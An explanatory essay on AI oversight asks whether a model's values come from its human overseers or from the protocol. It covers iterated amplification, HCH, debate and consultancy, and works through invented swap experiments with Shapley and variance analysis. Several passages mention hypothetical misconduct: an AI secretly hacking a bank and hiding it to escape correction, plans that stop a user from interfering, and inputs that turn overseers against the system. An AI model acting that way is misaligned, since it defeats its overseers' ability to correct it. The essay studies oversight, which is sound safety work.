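# Overseers or protocol: experiments that trace where an AI oversight system's values come from

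## What are the overseers and the protocol in an AI oversight system?

In an AI oversight system, someone judges what an AI model produces, and those judgements are used to steer the model, usually through further training. People do much of the judging. Other models may help them or stand in for them, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) still traces today's oversight to human judgement. The human overseers bring opinions to the work, and the protocol, the procedure they work under, determines which of those opinions they are asked for. Both could therefore shape the values of the finished model. An experimenter can try to separate their effects by changing one and leaving the other alone.

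### One piece of advice, judged two ways

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to tell a patient now about a scan finding that will upset her but whose meaning is still uncertain. The model recommends telling her now. Its developer wants people to judge that advice before training the model further.

The developer could show each person the whole case and ask whether the advice is good, or it could split the job. In the split version, one person works out the facts and how certain they are, another works out who is affected, and a third works out what the patient wants to know. A fourth person sees only those three answers and gives the verdict. Medical ethics already has something like this split version. *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* (Sokol, 2007) gives doctors a flowchart that turns the dilemma of whether to tell a patient a grim truth into a sequence of questions, with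 a checklist of moral considerations.

The example is useful because sensible people disagree about it and opinion has changed over time. Fifty years ago, doctors commonly kept a terminal cancer diagnosis from the patient, according to *A defence of causing patients to worry*, THIS Institute's summary of a bioethics paper by Cox and Fritz. Doctors now tend to tell patients more, but it remains unclear whether withholding upsetting news is right, especially when the diagnosis is uncertain. A panel of retired physicians and a panel of recent patients might well mark the same advice differently.

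Each person on such a panel is an *overseer*, meaning a person or model whose judgments steer an AI system. The *protocol* is the fixed procedure that determines what overseers see, what they are asked and how their answers are combined. The split version of the doctor case uses a *decomposition protocol*, which breaks a task into sub-questions, has them answered separately and combines the answers.

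The protocol also includes small choices about presentation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited raters from one pool and varied only what an AI fact-checking assistant showed them. Raters who saw the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence trusted it more appropriately.

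*Bandwidth* is how much information an overseer sees in a single step of a protocol. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares high-bandwidth overseers, which have between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the material as they can, with low-bandwidth overseers, which are allowed to handle only inputs from a fixed, finite set. The tight limit is a security measure, because some possible inputs may contain misleading arguments or blackmail that would turn an overseer against the system, and designers can hope to check a small set in advance. By one speculative estimate, a set of $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ would probably be unsafe. The smaller number is roughly how many two-word phrases a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows.

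In the doctor case, a high-bandwidth overseer reads the notes and the patient's own words. A low-bandwidth overseer might get only "diagnosis uncertain" and "patient wants to know", which leaves out much of what people use to form a moral impression.

"Values" needs a narrow definition to be measurable. A system's *measured values* are its scored tendencies on a stated set of test questions. If a model recommends disclosure on 160 of 200 questions, its score on that test is 80%. The score is weak evidence about questions unlike those 200, and it does not show whether a model has values in the sense that people do.

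### How judgments get into a model

The most common route is through *preference data*, which are recorded human ratings or comparisons of model answers used to train models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer in place of the raters. They then tune the first model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

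The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a preference rate of about 73%. The formula uses one score function for all raters. If half the raters always favour telling the patient and half always favour waiting, the best fit gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. The single score function is therefore a rule for combining people's answers, and so part of the protocol, even though it looks like a technical convenience.

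*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage, which, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, makes it considerably simpler to implement. Rafailov and colleagues start from the model that would be optimal under a given reward and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

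Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the starting model. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry depends only on differences between scores, so that term cancels. Developers can then adjust the model directly until it favours the answers that raters favoured.

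Both methods appeal to experimenters because the raters' comparisons enter as data, so one group's comparisons can be replaced with another's and the rest of the procedure rerun. But the starting model also influences the result, because training pulls the new model toward it with a strength that $\beta$ controls. That influence comes from neither the raters nor the questions they are asked.

### Amplification, and the ideal behind it

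Preference data depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Iterated amplification* is a proposal for tasks too large for raters to judge this way. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as alternating between two steps.

1. Amplify by decomposition. A human receives a question and poses sub-questions, the current model answers each of them, and the human composes an overall answer from the replies.
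2. Distil by training. The model learns to produce that overall answer directly, without the human or the intermediate steps.

Then the cycle repeats with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version based on imitation as repeatedly training a model $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, which denotes a human answering with access to $M$.

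At first the model answers at random, so the human effectively works alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a predictor to imitate how the human chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and they use it to generate most of the training examples.

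In the doctor case, the human might ask the model how reliable the scan is and what the patient has said about wanting news, then weigh the replies. Weighing them takes value judgments as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues say the same of their own example, which compares two designs for a public transit system. Theorists of amplification disagree about how much of the final system's values this weighing accounts for.

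*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised process that amplification tries to approximate. Paul Christiano (2018) describes it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in 2016, by imagining a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

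Readers immediately asked how the chain of questions ends. One commenter replied that each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller pieces, so answers eventually come back up the chain. Another worried that the definition might have several solutions, including one in which a "universal answer" brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that naming the human does not fix a unique HCH unless the chain is sure to end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. So even in the idealised version, the result depends on how Hugh divides and passes on questions as well as on who he is, and a protocol could prescribe how he does this.

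### Debate and consultancy

*Debate* gives the judge two opposed AI advisers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is the original proposal. Both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

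In a debate over the doctor's question, one agent might argue for telling the patient now and the other for waiting until a second scan. If the first claims that the patient asked for all results, the second can point to the note in which she asked for confirmed results only. The judge doesn't have to read the whole file, because the agents narrow the debate to the point they disagree on.

In *consultancy*, the judge has one adviser, who is assigned an answer to argue for. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. This imitates a bad case of RLHF, where the rater faces a persuasive model and cannot tell when it is misleading.

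Irving and colleagues already worried about the judge as well as the game, because people tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion, some more than others. The remedies they list include a majority vote of several judges, extra weight for the better ones, and different instructions. Weighting judges is partly a choice of overseers, while changing the instructions is a change of protocol.

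### Swapping one and keeping the other

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to see what it contributed. One basic ablation, the *overseer swap*, replaces the overseer population but keeps the protocol the same, and the resulting change in measured values is the *overseer effect*. The other basic ablation, the *protocol swap*, replaces the protocol but keeps the overseer population the same, and the resulting change is the *protocol effect*.

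Michael and colleagues come close to changing only the protocol. Their judges and debaters came from one group of 19 people, and the judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after consultancies. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because they started collecting debates in February 2023 and developed consultancy only in June, so the two conditions did not run fully in parallel. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

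A single swap can mislead, because the effect of changing the panel may depend on the protocol in use. Retired physicians and recent patients might disagree sharply about the doctor's dilemma as a whole, but hardly at all about whether the patient said she wanted to know. The *interaction* is how much the overseer effect differs between protocols. Measuring it requires a *crossed design*, an experiment that runs every overseer population under every protocol.

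These numbers help a developer decide what to improve. Suppose exchanging the panel changes the medical adviser's disclosure rate by 30 points, while exchanging the protocol changes it by three. The developer should then focus on recruitment, including who sits on the panel, whom they represent and how many there are from each group. If the figures were reversed, careful recruitment would make little difference, and the developer should redesign the questions and the way it combines the answers. The numbers also help in assessing public claims. A company that says its model reflects the public because it recruited a representative panel assumes a sizeable overseer effect. If the protocol flattens the differences between panels, the panel may be representative without making the model reflect the public.

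### What kinds of evidence there are

The most direct measurements compare the labels that different people give to the same answers in preference data. Fewer studies go on to train models on different groups' feedback and test the results. Other experiments split judgments into parts, or put judges through debate and consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both of these protocols with two groups of human judges, one with mainstream views on COVID-19 and one with sceptical views. AI models can also stand in for the human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues varied the judge model and the protocol across nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

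Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems simpler than amplification. No published experiment appears to swap overseer populations inside a full iterated amplification system. In the first experiments on amplification, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm in place of a human overseer, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using an actual human as the training signal "introduces complications". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

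In a more recent study with human raters, Shi and colleagues tested a method in which a model divides a task into subtasks, fills in the answers it is confident of and leaves the rest to the rater. Majority-style verdicts from groups of three raters were right 64.5% of the time, against 62.5% without help. But on the questions that the model got wrong on its own, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one of the eight datasets, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. These comparisons between conditions do not isolate the cause, but they suggest that a decomposition protocol can leave overseers so little to decide that swapping them in an experiment would barely change the results.

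These experiments also test accuracy more directly than values. Michael, Kenton, Shi and their colleagues all score judges against an answer key, and even the study of COVID-19 judges measures whether people end up right about the facts. The results are good evidence on whether a protocol helps a judge reach the truth, but weaker evidence on the doctor's dilemma, where two well-informed overseers can agree on every fact and still give opposite advice. Most of these experiments also use each judgment only once. Under amplification, the model learns from the judgment and then helps answer the next round of questions, so a slant in the overseers might grow or fade over successive rounds, and one-round experiments can't show which.

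## Where does the theory of amplification say the values come from?

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, hopes it can make an overseer far more capable while keeping the overseer's intentions. On that account, the values come mainly from the human. William Saunders worked through the same proposal but argued that if each person sees only a small piece of a task and follows written instructions, the good intentions have to be in the instructions.

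### Christiano's hope

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) illustrates the gain in ability with a weak question-answering system that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with access to the system asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The system answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person supplied the plan and the comparison. Answering this question hardly involves values, but deciding whether to tell a patient about an uncertain scan would.

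An appendix to the same post explains why the human's influence should persist through many rounds. Let $H$ stand for everything the human would do with the tools available, let $P$ be the amplification procedure, and start from an empty policy $\varnothing$ that does nothing. Then

$$\varnothing^{+} = P(H, \varnothing), \qquad \varnothing^{++} = P(H, \varnothing^{+}), \qquad \dots$$

The first amplified policy uses only the human, $H$. The second uses $H$ and the first policy, so one can also write it in terms of $H$ alone, and the same holds for every later round. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which Christiano calls $\Omega$ and describes as very similar to HCH. What $\Omega$ does depends only on $H$ and the protocol, $P$. An overseer swap changes $H$ and a protocol swap changes $P$, but the derivation doesn't show which matters more.

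Christiano writes in his post on HCH that, in the best case, the versions people could actually build would match the "enlightened judgment" of the human, provided the human is prudent and wise, but he calls it unclear whether they would. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests, and he leaves open whether a prudent human can get a system that is both capable and likely to reflect those interests.

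The intention Christiano most wants to preserve is corrigibility, which is narrower than a full set of moral opinions. An AI system is *corrigible*, roughly, if it tries to help its user and leaves the user in control. According to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2018), this includes helping people correct the AI's mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and clarify their own preferences. A retired physician and a recent patient may disagree about disclosure in general and still give the same advice about a particular woman, because both are trying to find out what she wants. Swapping one overseer for the other would then change little, even if the system had inherited its intentions perfectly from its overseer. A swap can reveal more when the patient's wishes are unknown and overseers fall back on their own opinions.

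### The route from the human to the trained model

For a system to inherit the human's intentions, they have to survive each of these steps:

1. The human reads the question and tries to help. He may misread it, or it may contain an argument or a threat that turns him against the user.
2. He divides it into sub-questions. A careless division can ask for something the user never wanted, even if he means well.
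3. Copies of him, or the current model, answer the sub-questions. They may lack the context of the whole, and one corrupted answer can corrupt whoever reads it. The more copies a task uses, the likelier it is that at least one goes wrong.
4. He combines the replies. He may fail to spot a bad one, or overlook a consideration that none of the sub-questions raised.
5. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly. It may reproduce the training examples and still behave differently elsewhere.
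6. The new model helps with the next round, and brings any fault it has picked up.

In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano writes that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," where "aligned" means trying to do what we want. A well-meaning human therefore doesn't guarantee a well-meaning system. He hopes an argument by induction can show that amplification avoids this problem. If the current model is trying to help, then a human working with many copies of it should be trying to help too, and so should the model that learns from their answers. He accepts that this argument is not trivial, and it might need a stronger assumption about what passes from one round to the next, or a different amplification procedure.

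The tree is so large that its middle steps are hard to picture. A reader of the HCH post proposed a version with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, 90% of them at the bottom. Christiano guessed that such a tree could start with no calculus and reach general relativity, though he noted that most people are less optimistic. *Capability amplification* uses a textbook on general relativity as a hard case. A person who has never met calculus may be unable to understand the theory within a day, so the tree has to write the book without any one copy of that person understanding it. A moral judgment could be split up in the same way, with a billion people each settling a fragment of the patient's case and nobody considering whether to tell her.

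A separate problem is that training may miss even a good target. A commenter on Saunders's post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who pursue many other things. The commenter was optimistic about using amplification to define the target but very worried about hitting it, both with amplification and with probably every other approach based on machine learning. In Christiano's notation, $\Omega$ is the target, but any experiment on a finished system measures the trained model instead.

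### When each person sees very little

Saunders at first pictured high-bandwidth overseers, but came to think that Christiano's approach relies on low-bandwidth ones. A low-bandwidth overseer cannot look at information outside its permitted inputs, but it can pass that information to copies of itself.

Saunders points out that if the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could record what the human does with each one and replace the human with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. By the same reasoning, if retired physicians and recent patients would fill in the table identically, swapping one group for the other as overseers cannot change the system's answer. Any values the system has must then come from how it arranges the questions or from training.

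An example that Saunders quotes from Christiano shows how small the pieces could be. Two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, defends that by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win this game quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in reverse to classify the image. The answer "cat" comes from the chain of claims above the pixel, and no plausible difference in moral outlook would affect how a judge reads the pixel itself.

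A commenter replied that the method works only if the judge can state what distinguishes the categories. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar faces without being able to say how. Moral perception may partly work this way. A doctor who has sat with a patient may sense that the patient isn't ready for the news, and a checklist of small questions might not capture what the doctor noticed.

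For this reason Saunders doubts that low-bandwidth amplification amounts to an AI learning to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn that. Another commenter objected that explicit reasoning is also human and often better than intuition, and that people don't become less human when they break down a maths problem. The reply was that low bandwidth can force people to reason explicitly even where they would trust their intuition more, and in steps so small that it is misleading to picture a large group of people deliberating.

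### A decomposition that changes the goal

In Saunders's clearest example, which goes back to an earlier post by Christiano, a seemingly natural way of splitting a question can lead to the wrong answer. The question "What action does the user want me to take?" is split into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The answer to the second is the action that scores highest on an approximate picture of the user's values, and the user may not want that action.

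In the case of the doctor's patient, suppose the first person thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants all the news at once, but passes on only "she wants to know". Telling her everything now gains 10 points if she does want that and loses 20 if she doesn't, while asking her first gains 8 either way. The second person compares 10 with 8 and recommends telling her. Someone who knew about the 60% estimate would value telling her at $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ and would recommend asking first. Both people meant well, and each correctly answered the question they received.

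Dai had assumed that the answer to the first question would include its own uncertainty, since leaving that out seemed too obvious a mistake. In the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano replied that including it is not enough. Whoever answers the second question must also know that the values are supposed to be the user's, so that they have a reason to learn more from the user. Even then, planning backwards from those values might lead them to a step such as preventing the user from interfering, which they should recognise as bad.

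Christiano thought that neither a better model of the user nor a less aggressive search for the best action would fix the second question: "It's just not a good question to be asking." He would instead ask what one should do, given one's best guess about the user's values. A person asked this can answer "check with her first". But he admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible.

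The example shows that changing the wording can change what a system aims at, even when the overseers stay the same. How often this would happen in practice probably depends on bandwidth, meaning how much each overseer can read. Someone who could read the whole file might still answer the bad question sensibly by pointing out that the patient's wishes are unclear, but someone who sees only "she wants to know" cannot repair the question.

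### Wei Dai's objection and the replies

Dai goes further than Saunders. He compares corrigibility to a translator's skill. An expert translates well when she sees a whole sentence in context, but she can't introspect on much of what she knows or apply it to isolated fragments. If people's sense of how to be helpful works the same way, splitting up the job of being helpful loses part of that sense. The amplified system would then take requests too literally and fail to notice when they were ambiguous.

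Christiano had already accepted a loss of ability. He proposed to keep breaking tasks down with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and to let the system learn the rest from outside sources, including human experts. Dai answered that this brings back the original dilemma, because large chunks of material from outside experts risk corrupting the process, while small chunks leave out what it needs to know. He also asked what amplification would add if the system had to learn helpfulness from outside anyway.

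Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure of intention. Dai imagined asking an AI to make money, only for the AI to secretly hack a bank because it did not know that its user would object. Christiano saw this as a lack of competence. He would call it a failure of corrigibility only if, for example, the AI hid the hack to escape correction. He wanted a starting point that avoids such deliberate evasion and grows more competent with amplification, and he called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection. Dai later said that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The distinction is hard to preserve in an experiment that scores answers, because a test of values would record a recommendation to hack the bank the same way whether it came from bad intentions or from ignorance of the user's morals.

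Saunders replied to Dai that overseers who see only a little at a time can still be well prepared. Specialists could write a manual on how to behave corrigibly, train the overseers to use it, and look for queries they handle badly. Dai suspected that such overseers would be "human transistors", mechanically doing what a computer program could do. Christiano gave two reasons to use people anyway. Even with tiny inputs, people can express far more than a hand-written program can, and amplification might make a correct but impossibly slow procedure fast enough to compete. If Saunders is right about the manual, much of what an experimenter might credit to the overseers would come from the people who wrote it.

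Saunders saw a trade-off between competence and good intentions. Overseers with more information should be more competent, including at predicting what a corrigible system would do, but the system's intentions might go wrong. Tight restrictions might protect the intentions but leave the system incompetent. He was unsure whether any middle point gives enough of both. One suggestion in the comments on his post was to let a high-bandwidth system design the core of a low-bandwidth one. A critic pointed out that a corrupted designer could build the corruption into its design. The reply was that a tree of $10^{20}$ steps might be likely to fail somewhere, while one of $10^{15}$ steps might be safe and still large enough for the job.

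### Does the human stay in the process?

In another online exchange about amplification, one researcher thought low-bandwidth overseers were unlikely to be competitive and expected the human to "drop out of the process fairly quickly". The human would mostly be useful at the beginning, until the model had learned to divide questions properly and could use copies of itself instead. The predictor that imitated the overseer in the first amplification experiments was already a step in this direction.

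The researcher assumed that models would change gradually, so that an amplified version of an earlier model could always check the current one. The other party to the exchange doubted this, because people sometimes solve problems in jumps and a future training algorithm might too. They added that the model and its overseer are both weak in the earliest rounds, when even a moderately capable training process might find answers that exploit the overseer's blind spots. The researcher replied that people would do the checking in those rounds, with tools good enough to let them understand simple models.

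If the human does drop out early, his influence remains mainly in the way of dividing and weighing questions that the model learned from him. His values might still be in the system, but replacing him in a late round would not reveal them.

### Predictions that an experiment could refute

These arguments give no sizes for any effect. They do suggest what swaps should find.

- With high-bandwidth overseers, differences between panels should survive amplification. If retired physicians and recent patients disagree about disclosure, the systems they oversee should still disagree after several rounds. It would count against Christiano's hope if the difference disappeared even though every overseer had seen the whole case and the panels differed in what they were trying to achieve.

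- The overseer effect should shrink as bandwidth falls, because people with different values will often answer a small factual question identically. An effect that stayed just as large would count against Saunders's account. This could happen if fragments still leave room for opinion. Suppose members of one panel favour disclosure on each fragment 55% of the time and members of another 45%. If nine independent answers go to a majority vote, disclosure wins about 62% of the time with the first panel and 38% with the second, so a gap of 10 points has grown to 24.

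- At low bandwidth, swapping whoever writes the decomposition should matter more than swapping whoever answers the leaf questions, the ones at the bottom that nobody divides further. In HCH the same person does both jobs, so the theory alone cannot separate them. If the leaf answerers turned out to matter more, the claim that the decomposition carries the intentions would be in trouble. A large effect of the writer would be a protocol effect, but the values behind it could still be human ones, namely the writer's.

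- Once the model divides questions by itself, swapping the original humans should change little unless the developer also reruns the early rounds. A large effect from a late swap would show that the humans had not dropped out after all.

- Distillation may add a change that neither the overseers nor the protocol explains. The trained model would then give different answers from the tree of people and models that it learned from, even with the same panel and the same decomposition. Close agreement between the two, for every combination of panel and protocol and on questions unlike the training examples, would count against this.

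## What does it mean to say that a share of a system's values comes from its overseers?

If a medical adviser recommends disclosure in 80% of test cases, nobody can divide those 80 points between its overseers and the protocol, because every judgment needed both an overseer to make it and a protocol to supply something to judge. Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, makes the same point about building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man prepares the mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. A claim about shares therefore has to be about how much the score changes when someone replaces the overseers, the protocol or both.

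### Effects as differences

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause $C$ with respect to an effect $E$ as

$$E(C_1 \;\&\; W) - E(C_0 \;\&\; W).$$

Here $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is the alternative we compare it with, and $W$ stands for the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. For example, the strength of a fertiliser is a plant's height with it minus the plant's height with no fertiliser, or with another brand. The difference may be small in poor soil and large in rich soil. So the strength of a cause depends on both the alternative and the background conditions.

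The same definition works for swaps. Let $Y(o,p)$ be the measured value of a system built with overseer population $o$ under protocol $p$, such as the percentage of test cases in which it advises disclosure. The starting model, the cases that overseers judge and the final test all stay fixed. Suppose there are two populations, $A$ and $B$, and two protocols, whole-answer judging ($w$) and decomposition ($d$). The overseer effect of replacing $A$ with $B$ under protocol $p$ is

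$$\Delta_O(p) = Y(B,p) - Y(A,p).$$

The protocol effect of replacing whole-answer judging with decomposition, for population $o$, is

$$\Delta_P(o) = Y(o,d) - Y(o,w).$$

The interaction is the difference between the two overseer effects:

$$I = \Delta_O(d) - \Delta_O(w) = Y(B,d) - Y(A,d) - Y(B,w) + Y(A,w).$$

Subtracting the two protocol effects, $\Delta_P(B) - \Delta_P(A)$, gives the same number. When $I$ is zero, the effects are *additive*, meaning that swapping the overseers changes the score by the same amount under either protocol.

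### An invented example

The scores below are fictitious. Population A is a panel of recent patients, and population B is a panel of retired physicians. Each cell shows the percentage of test cases in which the resulting system advises disclosure.

| Overseers | Whole-answer judging | Decomposition |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: recent patients | 80 | 60 |
| B: retired physicians | 40 | 50 |

Real scores would also vary by chance, so an experiment would need enough raters and training runs to tell an effect from noise. If we treat these scores as exact, the overseer effect is −40 points under whole-answer judging and −10 under decomposition. The protocol effect is −20 for the patients and +10 for the physicians. The interaction is +30, because decomposition narrows the gap between the panels from 40 points to 10. Rescaling the test could not remove this interaction, because decomposition lowers the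 patients' score and raises the physicians'.

Now suppose the developer starts with patients judging whole answers and ends with physicians working under decomposition. The score falls from 80 to 50, a change of −30. From the starting setup, swapping only the overseers changes the score by −40, and swapping only the protocol changes it by −20. These add up to −60, twice the actual change, and the interaction of +30 accounts for the difference.

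The developer could instead make the two changes one at a time and credit each with the movement it causes. Changing the panel first gives −40 for the overseers and then +10 for the protocol. Changing the protocol first gives −20 for the protocol and then −10 for the overseers. Both orders end at 50, but the effect credited to the overseers is four times as large in the first as in the second.

The *Shapley value* settles this by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in game theory as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. With two factors there are only two orders, so

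$$\phi_O = \frac{\Delta_O(w) + \Delta_O(d)}{2} = \frac{-40 - 10}{2} = -25,$$

$$\phi_P = \frac{\Delta_P(A) + \Delta_P(B)}{2} = \frac{-20 + 10}{2} = -5.$$

These add up to −30, as they should. The method gives each factor half of the interaction: $-40 + 15 = -25$ and $-20 + 15 = -5$. This is a reasonable convention when there is no reason to favour either order, but the scores don't require it. Decomposition changes how much the panel matters, and one could fairly credit that whole change to the protocol.

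### From points to percentages

To express effects as percentages, researchers commonly use the *analysis of variance*, a statistical method that divides up the variation in a set of scores. It writes each score as

$$Y(o,p) = \mu + \alpha_o + \beta_p + \gamma_{op}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the cells. The term $\alpha_o$ is the distance between population $o$'s average and $\mu$, $\beta_p$ is the same for protocol $p$, and $\gamma_{op}$ is whatever remains. Summing over all the cells, the overseer share is

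$$\frac{\sum \alpha_o^2}{\sum \left(Y(o,p)-\mu\right)^2}.$$

In the example, the overall average is 57.5. The patients average 70 and the physicians 45, so $\alpha_o$ is ±12.5. The protocols average 60 and 55, so $\beta_p$ is ±2.5, which leaves ±7.5 for $\gamma_{op}$. Squaring each term and adding across the four cells gives 625 for the overseers, 25 for the protocol and 225 for the interaction. The total is 875, so the shares are 71% for the overseers, 3% for the protocol and 26% for the interaction.

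Decomposition moved one system by 20 points and the other by 10, even though the protocol's share of the variance is only 3%. The share is small partly because the systems moved in opposite directions, so the movements mostly cancel in the averages and the rest counts as interaction. Variance shares also square the effects, which widens the overseers' lead over the protocol from five to one in the Shapley values to twenty-five to one.

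Now suppose we replace the retired physicians with a panel of newly qualified doctors, whose views are closer to the patients'. The patients and both protocols stay the same.

| Overseers | Whole-answer judging | Decomposition |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: recent patients | 80 | 60 |
| C: newly qualified doctors | 75 | 58 |

The overseer share falls from 71% to 3%, and the protocol share rises from 3% to 96%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 1%. Decomposition still lowers the patients' score by 20 points. The shares changed because the two panels now differ little and decomposition moves both the same way. Someone who knew only the percentages might conclude that the second experiment used a far more powerful protocol.

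### Lewontin's objection

Lewontin was writing about *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that an analysis assigns to genetic differences. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) explains that his main target was the inference that if IQ is highly heritable, spending more on education for groups with low scores will do little to raise their scores. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change of environment. Otherwise, inherited metabolic disorders would be untreatable. In the same way, a protocol share of 3% doesn't mean that changing the protocol would have little effect.

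He argues that it is a mistake to treat an analysis of variance as an analysis of causes. The analysis of variance is *local*, meaning that its result depends on which genotypes and environments are present in the population, and in what proportions. In the two tables above, panels take the place of genotypes and protocols take the place of environments, and the tables show what happens to the result when the panels change.

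Changing only the proportions of systems can have a similar effect. Suppose a company runs many systems, half under each protocol, and patients oversee nine-tenths of them while retired physicians oversee the rest. Each system scores exactly what the first table gives for its panel and protocol. The overseer share is now about 38% and the protocol share about 49%, so the protocol share is now the larger. When most systems have the same kind of overseer, differences between overseers can account for less of the variation, and the 20-point drop among the patients' systems largely determines the average difference between protocols.

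The statistics don't determine which proportions are right. *Diversity and its causes*, a discussion of Lewontin's work, raises this problem for genetics. Researchers could weight all genotypes and environments equally, choose weights to suit their interests, or use the mix that history has produced. An experimenter with panels could likewise weight them equally, copy a company's current pool of raters, or match the public. Each choice may suit some purpose, and each can give a different overseer share.

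Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total, although people tend to assume that it simply removes that source's share. The four scores in the first table have a variance of about 219, and the protocol's share of it is 3%. If the developer standardises on whole-answer judging, only the scores of 80 and 40 remain, and the variance nearly doubles to 400. Standardising on decomposition instead leaves the scores of 60 and 50 and cuts the variance by almost nine-tenths, to 25.

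Lewontin argues that researchers instead need the *norm of reaction*, a table or graph of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. He redraws data from an experiment by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who measured how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the chromosome that does best at one temperature may do worse than others at another. Nobody can draw such a graph for complex human traits, because researchers cannot raise the same genotype in a series of different environments. This is easier with overseers, because the same panel can work under both protocols, or random halves of it can work under one each. A crossed design directly produces a norm of reaction, such as the small one in the first table.

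### What additivity can and cannot rescue

Lewontin allows an exception when the effects are additive. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so an analysis of variance can reveal something general. He complains that researchers often assume additivity for poor reasons, such as simplicity or an earlier analysis that found little interaction. A narrow sample may show little interaction only because it left out the cases where the interaction is large.

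The second table could mislead in this way. Its interaction accounts for only 1% of the variation, and decomposition lowers the two scores by 18.5 points on average. An experimenter who had studied only patients and newly qualified doctors might therefore predict that decomposition would lower the retired physicians' system's score from 40 to 21.5, but the first table shows that it rises to 50.

Even when the overseer and protocol effects are perfectly additive, the overseer share depends on which panels are compared. Suppose the patients' scores are 80 and 60 under the two protocols, and another panel's are 40 and 20. The overseer effect is −40 under both protocols, the protocol effect is −20 for both panels, and the overseer share is 80%. If the other panel's scores were 75 and 55 instead, the effects would still be additive and the protocol effect would still be −20, but the overseer share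 would drop to 6%.

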